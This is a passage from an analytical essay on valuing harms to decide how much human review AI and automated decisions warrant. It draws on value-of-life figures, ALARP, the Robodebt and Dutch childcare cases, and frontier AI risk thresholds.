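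If the service relies on its ordinary reviewers' records, it needs 10,000 clean cases at *k* = 1 whatever their detection rate, because reviewers who miss more errors produce clean runs more easily but their work is also worth less. A reviewer who catches nothing will have a perfect record, and the calculation will correctly show that this review is a waste of money, but not that the AI system is safe. Under the ALARP test, the service would still have to consider better review before it settled for none. It should therefore have more careful checkers examine the test cases, or plant known errors to measure what its reviewers miss.

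An operator needs less evidence to remove reviewers who sometimes override correct decisions. If reviewers wrongly override 1 in 10,000 correct decisions, the break-even error rate at *k* = 10 is about 1 in 3,080, and a perfect checker needs about 9,200 clean cases rather than 40,000. The service would first need a large sample to measure how often reviewers make this mistake.

The rule of three also assumes that the test cases resemble the ones that will go unreviewed. Cases collected in summer may include few of the winter illnesses that the AI system confuses. An update to the system can make the old results irrelevant, so the service should repeat the test unless it can show that the update did not affect how the system sorts requests.

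### Utah's acne prescriptions

A pilot program in Utah reduces physician review in stages. Since 5 October 2026, the state has let an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (Becker's Hospital Review, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect. For patients 101 to 500, physicians review the decisions afterwards, and after that they check only a weekly sample.

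Although British law does not apply in Utah, the pilot there avoids part of the reverse ALARP problem because the state announced from the start that full review was temporary. Nobody could therefore reasonably treat full review as a permanent safeguard, but each reduction in review still has to be justified with numbers.

If physicians would catch every error and find none in the first 100 patients, the error rate is probably below 3%. If they find none in 500, it is probably below 0.6%. If they catch only 40% of errors, these limits rise to 7.5% and 1.5%. The health service's figures give a break-even error rate of 0.075%, so even with perfect checking, the limit after 500 patients with no errors would still be eight times the break-even rate.

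But those figures assume that one uncorrected error in 50 kills someone. Nolla's AI system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, and most mistakes would probably cause irritation or a few wasted weeks. The table shows how harmful the average error would have to be for further routine review to be worthwhile, again assuming that a review costs £12 and catches 40% of errors. It also assumes that checking during the pilot was perfect, and uses the highest error rate consistent with finding no errors.

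| Clean cases | Highest likely error rate | Harm per error that justifies review, *k* = 1 | The same, *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | £1,000 | £500 |
| 500 | 0.6% | £5,000 | £2,500 |

HSE's checklist values a minor illness, with up to a week off work, at £530 in 2003 prices. If the average prescribing error does that much harm, 100 clean cases are enough to justify ending full review at *k* = 1, but not quite at *k* = 2. 500 clean cases are enough by a wide margin at either factor, and would still be if inflation had doubled the £530. If the physicians caught only 40% of errors during the pilot, the limits after 500 cases would fall to £2,000 at *k* = 1 and £1,000 at *k* = 2, both still above £530.

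A rare serious error could change this result. Suppose that in one error in 1,000, the patient's "acne" is really a skin cancer and the delay in treating it kills them. At a VSL of £2 million, this adds £2,000 to the average harm per error, raising it to £2,530, just above the £2,500 limit at *k* = 2. The first 500 patients would be very unlikely to include such a case, so the pilot's results cannot rule out such errors. Utah would have to rely on other protections, such as a rule that the AI system must refer any unusual spot to a doctor.

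The weekly sample has a different purpose, to catch a system that gets worse. Suppose physicians check 20 prescriptions a week and an update raises the error rate to 2%. Even if they miss nothing, they have only a 33% chance of finding an error in any one week, and would need about seven and a half weeks to have a 95% chance. That delay may be acceptable for mild skin irritation, but a service that sorted urgent patients would need a much larger sample, or a full check of the first few thousand decisions after every update.

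## What do value-of-life figures leave out?

In the Utah pilot, the case for further review depended on how much harm the average prescribing error does. An average doesn't show differences between people. A VSL also covers only death, but most AI decisions put something else at risk, such as an income, a job or a person's liberty. Some critics object to pricing these things at all.

### Should everyone's life have the same value?

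Willingness to pay for safety rises with income, so a VSL based on each person's own willingness to pay would be higher for richer people. In the health service example, reviewing a low-risk request costs £12 and prevents £3.56 of expected harm at a VSL of £2 million. If the VSL rose in proportion to income, the review would pass at *k* = 1 only for patients who earned at least 3.4 times the average, even if patients who earned less described the same symptoms.

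Most regulators avoid this by using one figure for everyone. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has called that "a serious mistake". In *Valuing Life* (2004), he argued that if willingness to pay is the right basis for a VSL, the value should vary with the risk and, more controversially, with the person. A single figure makes some people buy more safety than they want and gives others less than they want.

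Sunstein (2023), in *Inequality and the Value of a Statistical Life*, examines when using one average VSL for everyone harms the poor. Suppose that poor people have a VSL of $1 million, rich people have a VSL of $20 million, and the government uses an average of $10 million. A poor person would pay $10 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, but the government values removing it at $100. If a car safety rule removes this risk but adds $100 to the price of every car, poor buyers lose, because they would rather have kept the money. If taxpayers fund the measure, poor people get the same safety for little or nothing, though they could still lose if the money came out of a programme they needed more.

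The argument for individual values is therefore strongest where the people protected pay the whole cost. Sunstein calls these the "Easy Cases". Few consequential AI decisions are like that. Benefit claimants and job applicants, for example, do not pay for the systems that assess them. A cheap private clinic that passed the cost of review on to its customers would come closer, and using a single high value for everyone could raise its prices beyond what some of them can afford.

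Supporters of a single figure also argue that it respects people's equality, and that officials would insult poor people by assigning them a lower one. Those reasons apply even in the Easy Cases. They seem decisive for a public service, which owes every patient the same care.

In most American states, damages for a death depend largely on the income the victim would have earned (Posner and Sunstein, 2005, *Dollars and Death*). An operator that reviews AI decisions only to avoid lawsuits therefore has more reason to check those about high earners. A minimum review requirement based on a single VSL would not vary with income, though any review the operator adds still could.

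### The "senior death discount"

An older person who dies usually loses fewer years of life than a younger one. In the early 2000s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried a lower value for older people in some analyses. The Center for Effective Government, a campaign group, reported in *EPA Blasted for 'Senior Death Discount'* (2003) that the agency valued people over 70 at $2.3 million each and younger people at $3.7 million. The group says EPA used these values for a rule on snowmobile emissions and for the Clear Skies plan to cut pollution from power stations.

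Older people protested, some wearing stickers that read "Senior Discount, 37% off" or similar, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Placing Lower Value on Senior Lives Stirs Anger*. On 7 May 2003 EPA's head, Christine Todd Whitman, dropped the discount. Grist quoted her as saying "I'm not in the business of putting a price on life", and reported that EPA would instead estimate the years of life a policy gained or lost. Like the J-value, that method gives less weight to older people's lives. If a year of life is worth £50,000, preventing a death is worth £2 million when the person has 40 years left and £500,000 when they have ten.

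Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Health and wellbeing approaches* (2026) suggests, as a rule of thumb, valuing deaths where a measure mainly prevents deaths, years of life where it changes how long people live, and QALYs where it also affects their daily health. But the choice is partly moral. A hospital that counted years would check children's referral letters before those of pensioners with the same risk. Someone who thinks everyone deserves a fair share of life might approve, while someone who thinks everyone has an equal claim to protection would not, and economic evidence cannot settle their disagreement.

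### Is a death from cancer twice as bad?

HSE's checklist makes one exception to its single figure, doubling the value for deaths from cancer. In 2001 HSE said it believed cancer was the only cause of death that people would pay extra to avoid, and it promised research to test this.

In the HSE-funded study *Dread and latency impacts on a VSL for cancer risk reductions*, McDonald, Chilton and colleagues (2016) asked about 160 people to choose between a higher risk of dying on the road and a higher risk of dying of cancer. They varied the risks to find the point at which each person considered the two equally bad. The word "cancer" made no measurable difference, since people minded the two deaths equally when both were ten years away and followed two weeks of illness. Participants cared a great deal about a long illness before death, and much less about deaths far in the future.

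The table applies their estimates to HSE's current value for a fatal injury, £2.264 million in 2025 prices (*Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*).

| Illness before death | Delay before symptoms | Value compared with a road death | Value of preventing the death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 5 years | 3.21 times | £7.3 million |
| 15 months | 8 years | 1.23 times | £2.8 million |
| 9 months | 22 years | 0.23 times | £0.5 million |
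| HSE's rule for any cancer | | 2 times | £4.5 million |

These numbers are rough. For example, 58% of the people who answered both questions treated delays of 10 and 25 years alike. But the pattern suggests that doubling is too much for workplace dust that causes cancer decades later, and may be too little for a cancer that is already growing.

A patient whose cancer an AI system misses is in the second position. If all the deaths at stake were from cancer and the value were doubled, the health service would have to review its low-risk requests once *k* reached about 1.7, rather than 3.375. But the patient would have been ill and had treatment even if the system had graded the request correctly, so the error did not cause all of the suffering that makes people fear cancer. Valuing the extra illness separately, as the OECD has recommended, would avoid attributing all of that suffering to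 the error.

### Pricing harms short of death

Illness is the easiest of the other harms to price. NICE, which assesses treatments for the health service in England, can now recommend medicines within a threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY. This range took effect in April (NICE, 2026) and replaced one that started at £20,000. The change makes little difference to the breast screening example, where one radiologist beside the AI system would still cost about 51 times too much at £25,000. NICE can go up to £300,000 for treatments of ultra-rare diseases, so the health service pays more for some patients' QALYs than for others'.

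NICE's range reflects what the health service will pay for a QALY. The British Treasury puts a QALY's value to society much higher, at about £70,000. The Treasury also values wellbeing directly. Its *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) values a one-point rise in life satisfaction (on a scale of 0 to 10), lasting one year for one person, at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. This measure covers harms such as loneliness, humiliation and fear of eviction, which may never make anyone ill.

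HSE's new unit costs split the cost of a work-related illness among those who bear it. An illness that keeps a worker off for a week or more costs society £51,100, of which the employer bears £10,300, or about a fifth. For a death, the employer bears about a twentieth. An employer who bears so small a share has even less reason to pay for review than the hospital that bore a quarter of the harm.

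Courts have put prices on lost liberty. In *Thompson v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (1997), the English Court of Appeal suggested about £500 for the first hour of a wrongful detention and £3,000 for the first 24 hours, before inflation. Suppose that these sums have doubled, that one in ten facial recognition matches is wrong, and that a careful second look costs £50 and catches 60% of wrong matches. If each wrong match would otherwise lead to a day in custody, the look prevents

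0.1 × 0.6 × £6,000 = £360

of harm. It is worth making even at *k* = 1.

Awards for longer imprisonment are much lower per day. In 2025 ministers announced a limit of £1.3 million for people who had wrongly spent ten years or more in prison, or at most £356 a day. A day in the tenth year of prison is hardly better than the first day in a police cell, so these sums reflect public budgets and legal convention as well as harm.

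A lost job is even harder to value. If an AI system wrongly rejects the best applicant, someone else gets the post and the salary, so an economist adding up gains and losses might find only a small net loss. That total leaves out the injustice to the rejected applicant and any tendency of the system to reject members of one ethnic group more often.

### A benefit that stops by mistake

The same problem affects a refused benefit. Suppose an AI system wrongly stops a payment of £400 a month, and the government repays the £1,200 three months later. Economists call the payment a transfer, because stopping it made taxpayers £1,200 richer for a while at the claimant's expense. In a simple cost-benefit analysis, the gain and the loss cancel out, even if the government never repays the money.

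The harm comes from what the claimant goes through without the money. Suppose that a typical claimant's life satisfaction falls by 1.5 points for the three months. At the Treasury's price, that costs

1.5 × 0.25 × £13,000 = £4,875.

Suppose also that an official can check a decision for £20 before the payment stops, and catches half of the errors. If 5% of the decisions are wrong, a check prevents

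0.05 × 0.5 × £4,875 ≈ £122

of harm, about six times its cost. The table compares this with other ways to price the same three months. It assumes that the claimant loses a fifth of full health for that time, or that one claimant in ten falls ill for a week or more. It leaves out HSE's financial costs, since many claimants have no job to be absent from.

| Method | Harm from one error | Error rate above which a check is worthwhile at *k* = 1 |
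|---|---|---|
| QALYs, at NICE's lower limit | £1,250 | 3.2% |
| HSE's human cost of illness | £2,770 | 1.4% |
| QALYs, at the Treasury's value | £3,500 | 1.1% |
| Treasury's wellbeing value | £4,875 | 0.8% |

An analyst should use only one of these methods, since they measure overlapping harms. The highest value is about four times the lowest, but estimates of the VSL vary at least as much. With an error rate of 5%, the check is required whichever method the analyst uses.

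### Would these prices have stopped Robodebt?

Australia removed almost all human review from a large benefits system. Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was a simple automated system that did not use machine learning. It compared the income that people declared to the welfare agency, Centrelink, with the income that employers reported to the tax office.

People had always looked into such mismatches before. *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*, by Meers, Durvasula and colleagues at the Commonwealth Ombudsman, describes the old procedure. An officer asked the person for payslips and, if that failed, generally wrote to the employer for payroll records. The officer could spread a year's earnings evenly over the fortnights only after trying every other way of finding the real figures. Officers investigated about 20,000 cases a year.

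Robodebt sent out about 20,000 letters a week. If a recipient did not provide other figures, the system averaged their income automatically. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging turns this into A$1,000 a fortnight all year, so the person appears to have hidden that income in every fortnight on benefits. By law, entitlement depended on what people actually earned each fortnight, so this person might owe nothing.

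According to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reprints the public inquiry's overview, the government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. The debts came to about A$1.7 billion and involved 433,000 people (China Daily, 2025). Some victims went without food, and some died by suicide.

Whether the benchmark would have required a person to check each debt depends on the monetary value placed on the harm from a wrong debt. *Ombudsman slams Centrelink debt system* (Bushell-Embling, 2017) gives a reported error rate of 20%. Suppose the old kind of investigation cost A$400 and caught 80% of the errors. Each investigation would then have prevented, on average, 16% of the harm from one wrong debt.

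Excluding refunds, two settlements paid very different amounts for that harm. The government paid about A$112 million in 2022, and 54% of recipients got less than A$300 (Money magazine, *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*). In June 2026 a court approved another A$475 million for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each (SBS News, *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*, 2026).

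| Price of a wrong debt | Harm prevented by one investigation | *k* needed to require it |
|---|---|---|
| A$300, the most that 54% of people got in 2022 | A$48 | 8.3 |
| A$800, which adds a 1 in 10,000 risk of suicide at a VSL of A$5 million | A$128 | 3.1 |
| A$3,800, the average in the 2026 settlement | A$608 | 1 |

The benchmark would have required the investigations at the 2026 price, but at the 2022 price only if *k* was above 8. The first settlement did not reflect what the Royal Commission later uncovered. An official doing this calculation in 2015 would have had neither price, and could easily have chosen a low one. The suicide risk in the table is invented, but avoiding even a risk that small would be worth more than most people received in 2022.

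Requiring the investigations would probably have ended most of the scheme. The department expected to make 783,000 assessments in 2016–17, which at A$400 each would have cost A$313 million, nearly as much as the A$340 million a year the government hoped to save from the wider package of measures. The old investigations had already covered the files with the largest mismatches, so most of the remaining debts were probably small. Like Cigna with its nerve tests, the department would have done better to leave many of these people alone. According to AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down*, the scheme saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million.

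The 20% error rate also understates the problem. In 2019 the Federal Court declared that averaged income could not establish a debt, so every debt that rested only on averaging was unlawful. A reviewer who had to follow the department's rules would have approved those debts. The Ombudsman's office, whose job was to find such faults, concluded in 2017 that the debts were accurate on the information available. In 2014 the department responsible for welfare policy had been advised by its own lawyers that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Acting on that advice would have prevented more harm than hundreds of thousands of reviews by officials who accepted the rule.

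### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Over more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud or punished them harshly for small mistakes. Many had to repay tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 the authority used a self-learning model to choose which applications people would check, and the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. By 2025 it had recognised roughly 40,000 parents as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000, for a minimum total of about €1.2 billion.

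If a wrong accusation costs €30,000, almost any competent review is worth its cost. A €100 check that catches half of the errors is worthwhile once more than 1 in 150 accusations is wrong. Officials did review the applications that the model rated as risky, but Amnesty International found in 2021 that they received no explanation of its scores. An official who saw a high score and a foreign name could easily have gone looking for something wrong.

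The law made matters worse because, until the highest administrative court changed its view in October 2019, a parent who had failed to pay a small part of the childcare bill could lose the whole year's benefit. A reviewer who noticed that this was absurd had little power to change it. The benchmark would have required review at these prices, but review would have protected parents only if the reviewers had information, time and the authority to depart from the rule.

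### A right to a person, whatever it costs

European data protection law gives people some rights to human review that do not depend on cost. Article 22 of the GDPR allows a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects only if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The organisation must normally handle these requests free of charge. It can refuse or charge a fee if a request is manifestly unfounded or excessive, but not because a review would cost more than it is worth.

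In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made this right harder to avoid. A lender had refused a loan to a woman in Germany after receiving information from SCHUFA, a company that calculates credit scores. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA could have said it made no decision, the lender could have said a person made it, and the borrower would have had no protection.

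Britain has a looser rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations automate most significant decisions if they tell the person, listen to any objection, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, including health data, so a hospital has less freedom to automate than a shop. These rules would probably still apply if a doctor signed each rejection after 1.2 seconds, since that is hardly meaningful human involvement.

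### Why might someone deserve a human answer?

One argument for a right to human review is that people are entitled to be heard. For example, an AI system might stop a claimant's benefit because their income looked too high, when their employer had paid two months' wages on the same day. The claimant can explain this to an official, who can understand and respond. On this view, a system that ignores the explanation fails to respect the claimant's dignity, even if it is right about 99% of claimants. The hearing has value even when the official upholds the decision. The review formula would give such a hearing no value, because it counts only corrected errors.

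The other argument is that someone with authority should be accountable for a decision and able to give reasons for it. Robodebt's notices did not explain how the system had calculated the debt, so people could not tell what they had to disprove. But putting a person in the process does not always make the right person accountable. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who is blamed when a system they barely controlled fails. A junior official who approves 500 decisions a day might be in that position. The minister or manager who chose the system is usually a better person to hold to account.

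A patient might reasonably reject both arguments and prefer the more accurate decision. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, people who overrode a confident AI system usually made matters worse. This is a good reason to make review available on request rather than compulsory, so that people can choose between a quick automated answer and a hearing.

### Can anyone price a life?

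Frank Ackerman, an economist, and Lisa Heinzerling, a lawyer, reject the whole method in *Priceless* (2004). They argue that life and health have no meaningful price, and that what people pay to avoid a tiny risk does not show what preventing actual deaths is worth. They also object that totals don't show who suffers, and that discounting makes deaths in the distant future look trivial. They want governments to decide openly, with attention to fairness and precaution, rather than present a moral choice as a calculation.

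The objection to judging harm only by its total applies to biased hiring software. The disproportion factor does not answer this objection, because the factor multiplies the harm without regard to who suffers it.

The usual reply, which Sunstein makes as well as the OECD, is that officials set a price whenever they decide how much protection to pay for. Australia's government never published a price for a wrong debt. But on the figures above, anyone who knowingly gave up a A$400 investigation that would have prevented 16% of the harm valued a wrong debt at less than

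A$400 / 0.16 = A$2,500.

Had the department written that number down, someone might have asked whether it was enough for months of debt collectors' letters.

Ackerman and Heinzerling could answthat a number worked out after a decision was not the reason for it. A parliament does not ban torture because it has found that the costs exceed the benefits, even though an economist could work out an implied price. That answer works for a right with a limited cost, but it does not help a health service decide how many of its million requests to read, because reading all of them takes money from other patients, some of whom may die. The service has to choose a number, and it is better to choose it openly so that others can check it.

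### Combining the right with the benchmark

The two approaches can be combined, with a right determining who must get a review on request and the benchmark determining how much review the operator must provide beyond that. This fits HSE's rule that a cost-benefit analysis cannot override a statutory duty.

A right to human review on request need not be expensive. If patients asked for a person in 1% of the health service's 900,000 low-risk requests, and a careful review with a phone call cost £60, the service would spend £540,000 a year, compared with £10.8 million for reviewing every request.

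It also leaves many people unprotected. In Robodebt's 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact after a letter. Some had moved house, and others did not understand what they were being asked to do. Suppose a benefits agency stops 100,000 payments, 5,000 of them wrongly, and 40% of the people wrongly cut off ask for a review and get their money back. That leaves 3,000 errors among 98,000 decisions, or about 3.1%. At the Treasury's wellbeing value, a routine £20 check on each remaining decision prevents about £75 of harm on average, so the benchmark still requires it. At NICE's lower limit, the check prevents about £19 of harm, so it narrowly fails at *k* = 1 but passes at any factor above about 1.05.

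Requests for review also reveal errors that affect people who never ask for one. Australian tribunal members repeatedly set aside Robodebts because income averaging could not prove that anyone owed money. The department corrected those cases but kept using averaging in others. Terry Carney, a former tribunal member, argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that later reforms protect individual rights better than they deal with the structural causes of such harm. A rule that combined rights with the benchmark would therefore also need to require an operator that loses a review to recheck other people's cases where the same grounds apply, whether or not those people have complained.

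## Does the test hold when one AI failure could kill many people?

One faulty update can make an AI system repeat the same error thousands of times. Suppose the health service that sorts a million requests for urgent care a year installs an update that wrongly tells 1% of patients they can wait. If one in 50 of these errors kills someone, about 50 people will die in three months unless somebody notices. If the chance of such an update is 1 in 1,000 a year, it would cause an average of 0.05 deaths a year, compared with 10 from the system's ordinary errors without human review. For a patient who makes one request a year, the added risk is 1 in 20 million, far below the level HSE calls broadly acceptable.

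### Limits on accidents with many deaths

HSE has a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. It regards an accident that kills 50 or more as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The frequency of the faulty update would be five times that limit, although the risk to each patient is tiny.

The limit is based on the risk from industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, which ministers judged just tolerable for people nearby after improvements. HSE applies it directly only to major industrial sites and warns that it may not suit burst dams or crushes in sports stadiums. An inspector might also doubt that 50 deaths spread over three months count as a single event. The health service could therefore use the figure as a guide, but it is not a legal limit on AI systems.

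To set limits for accidents of other sizes, engineers use FN-curves, which plot the frequency *F* of accidents that kill *N* or more people against *N*. HSE's guidance for major chemical hazards, since withdrawn, assumed a slope of −1 on logarithmic axes, so an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare:

*F* = 0.01 / *N*.

TÜV Rheinland's *Societal risk criteria* points out that a steeper line reflects an aversion to many deaths at once. With a slope of −2, an accident ten times as deadly must be a hundred times as rare.

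| Deaths in one accident | Highest yearly frequency, slope −1 | Highest yearly frequency, slope −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 500 or more | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 5,000 or more | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 50 million |

Regulators disagree widely about these limits. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a survey of limits for accidents with 1,000 deaths. British criteria for transporting dangerous substances allow a frequency of 1 in a million a year, whereas Swiss criteria for fixed installations and tunnels allow only 1 in 100 billion.

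### Do 100 deaths at once count for more than 100 separate deaths?

HSE's guidance has been inconsistent about whether deaths should be given more weight when many people die at once. Under its solicitor's guidance, quoted in HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, judgements of gross disproportion should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go". In its withdrawn chemical guidance, HSE noted that research had questioned giving such deaths extra weight, and preferred to count the expected number of deaths.

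Giving extra weight to deaths in disasters can lead to more deaths overall. Suppose a railway can afford only one of two measures. The first removes a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a crash that kills 100 people, so it prevents 0.1 deaths a year on average. The second prevents an average of 0.2 deaths a year in accidents that kill one person each. A regulator who counts each death in a disaster as 2.5 deaths will choose the first measure, and on average one more person will die every ten years than with the second.

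The wider damage from a disaster doesn't justify giving the disaster extra weight, because the benefit of preventing it already includes that damage. Disasters also provoke public anger. After the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, there was a public inquiry and HSE had to spend heavily on staff and reorganisation. HSE (2025) takes such reactions into account when it designs regulations, but tells duty-holders to leave them out of an ALARP comparison.

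The choice between counting expected deaths and setting a limit affects how much review the health service must provide. Suppose reviewers check 100 random requests a day, at £12 per request, and catch 40% of errors. After a faulty update, they would find two errors in about five days on average. They would find an ordinary error only about once every 50 days, so two in a week should raise suspicion. About three people would have died by then, instead of 50.

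The checks cost £438,000 a year and prevent 0.047 deaths a year from faulty updates, a benefit worth £94,000 at a VSL of £2 million. On that benefit alone, the service has to make them only if *k* is at least 4.7. Under a fixed limit of 1 in 5,000, it would have to make them, or do something equally effective, whatever the value of *k*. Testing each update on 1,000 old requests with known answers would be much cheaper and would reveal about ten errors before the update reached any patients.

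### Where the value of a statistical life breaks down

The VSL is a price for small risks, so it doesn't work for large ones. At $10 million per life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the average American produces (about $85,000) or consumes (about $56,000) in a year.

People cannot pay more than they have, and each further dollar is harder to give up than the last. Suppose someone can spend $560,000 over the next ten years. Under a common assumption about how satisfaction rises with spending (that it falls short of its maximum by an amount proportional to 1/consumption), the most they would pay to remove a risk *p* is

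(*p* × $10 million) / (1 + *p* × $10 million / $560,000).

| Risk of death removed | Risk multiplied by the VSL | Most the person would pay | Implied value of preventing one death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 | $100 | $10 million |
| 1% | $100,000 | $85,000 | $8.5 million |
| 10% | $1 million | $359,000 | $3.6 million |
| 50% | $5 million | $504,000 | $1 million |

A regulator who applies the usual VSL to a large risk will therefore overstate what people would pay to reduce it. But the VSL also leaves out much of what a catastrophe would destroy. A parent who pays for a safer car normally assumes that their children will outlive them, so the price doesn't reflect the value of preventing a catastrophe that nobody survives.

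### How much is it worth spending to prevent extinction?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) applies the value of a statistical life to the chance that AI kills everyone. The paper starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

The model has a single moment of danger, ten years away. Let δ be the chance of extinction without safety spending, φ the share of that risk that spending could ever remove, and ξ the fraction of the removable part that one whole year's GDP would remove. If society spends a share *s* of GDP on safety every year for *T* years, the remaining risk is

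(1 − φ)δ + φδ(1 − ξ)<sup>*sT*</sup>.

Jones's main case sets δ at 1%, φ and ξ at one half, and *T* at 10. Society should increase safety spending until another dollar of safety is worth no more than another dollar of consumption. If only people alive today count, the best level of spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%.

| Assumption changed from the main case | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
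|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of extinction is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of extinction is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% |
| VSL is $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with varying assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1% of the runs, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said the right amount was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". Even 1% of American GDP would be more than $310 billion a year.

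The main result is hard to reconcile with a VSL of $10 million. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP, or about $88,000 per person if GDP equals consumption, as the model assumes. This spending lowers each person's risk of death by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth about $33,000 at that VSL. The cost per death averted is about $27 million.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of time units. The model values a life at 180 years of consumption, but compares this with ten years' consumption as if it were one year's. Correcting the mismatch divides the value of a life by ten, which has the same effect in the model as dividing the risk by ten. The 15.8% figure then applies to a 10% risk of extinction, the 8.3% figure applies to a 5% risk, and optimal spending at a 1% risk is zero.

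Large spending can still pass the corrected test. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Even at a risk of 1%, smaller sums could pass if the cheapest safety measures do more good than the model assumes. Spending 0.1% of GDP a year for ten years would cost $560 per person. At $10 million per life, that would be worthwhile if it removed about 1/180 of that 1% risk. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue that standard cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes, without relying on the welfare of future generations.

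### ALARP and an infinite loss

ALARP has entered the debate over frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. Koessler and colleagues distinguish two kinds of limit a developer might set. A capability threshold describes what a model can do, such as give useful instructions for making a biological weapon. A risk threshold states how likely a given amount of harm is allowed to be. A developer could use two risk thresholds, as HSE does, and apply ALARP between them.

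Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds better in principle than capability thresholds, because these refer directly to harm. But estimates of AI risk are unreliable, and a developer that wants to release a model has a reason to produce low ones. They therefore recommend basing decisions mainly on capability thresholds, and using risk thresholds to help set them.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) look at safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. They write that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity "would appear to be infinite". They argue that ALARP eases this problem, because a developer may release the system once the money and effort needed to reduce the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction.

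The arithmetic does not support them. Let *L* be the loss and Δ*p* the amount by which a measure lowers its probability. A developer may refuse the measure only if its cost *C* satisfies

*C* > *k* × Δ*p* × *L*.

If *L* is infinite, the right-hand side is infinite for any reduction in risk. No finite cost is then grossly disproportionate, so the developer must adopt every measure that reduces the risk at all, including not releasing the model. The formula also cannot rank the measures, because each has an infinite benefit. A developer who rejects a precaution as too costly has implicitly treated the loss as finite.

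One solution is to bound the loss. Valuing 8 billion lives at £2 million each gives £16 quadrillion, so lowering the risk of extinction by 1 in a billion is worth £16 million. With *k* = 10, a developer would have to spend up to £160 million on that reduction and could refuse a measure that cost £1 billion. This bound leaves out future generations, and it applies the VSL to small changes in risk, where the VSL is most reliable.

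A bound alone would let a developer release a model with a 5% chance of killing everyone, if every further precaution were expensive enough. HSE holds that society may find some consequences too extreme to risk "however small the likelihood". The test therefore also needs an upper limit on the probability, as it does for individual risk. A regulator could instead use the limit without valuing the loss, but would then have no way to decide which precautions a developer should take once the risk was below the limit.

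HSE's existing limit is little help in choosing that number. HSE designed the line for chemical plants, and extending it to 8 billion deaths with a slope of −1 gives a maximum frequency of 1 in 800 billion a year. No developer could show that its model met a limit that low.

### Who decides what risk is acceptable?

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI developers promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes the safety frameworks that companies have since published, which set capability thresholds that trigger measures such as tighter security or a pause in deployment.

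These thresholds give little information about probability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework 4% for setting a risk tolerance. The framework ruled out certain risks of "severe harm" without defining the term, and the reviewers wanted it to set a maximum probability for a stated amount of harm.

Many developers also judge a model by its marginal risk, the amount it adds to some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that they use different baselines. If the baseline includes competitors' latest models, five companies could each in turn add one percentage point to the risk of a disaster and call that addition small, even though the total would rise by five points. HSE's bands avoid this problem because they limit the total risk from an activity.

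The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the same gap. Under the code, providers of the most advanced models are meant to define measurable risk tiers in advance, based on what the models can do, and to release a model only when all systemic risks are acceptable. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the providers themselves choose the acceptable level. Fixing that level in advance makes it harder for a company to relax its standards just before a release, but the company can still choose a lax standard at the start.

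The code is voluntary, and a provider may show in other ways that it complies with the AI Act. The European Commission has had the power to enforce the underlying duties since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It could challenge a lax threshold, but the code contains no figure like HSE's 1 in 5,000 for comparison.

### Human review when nobody knows the error rate

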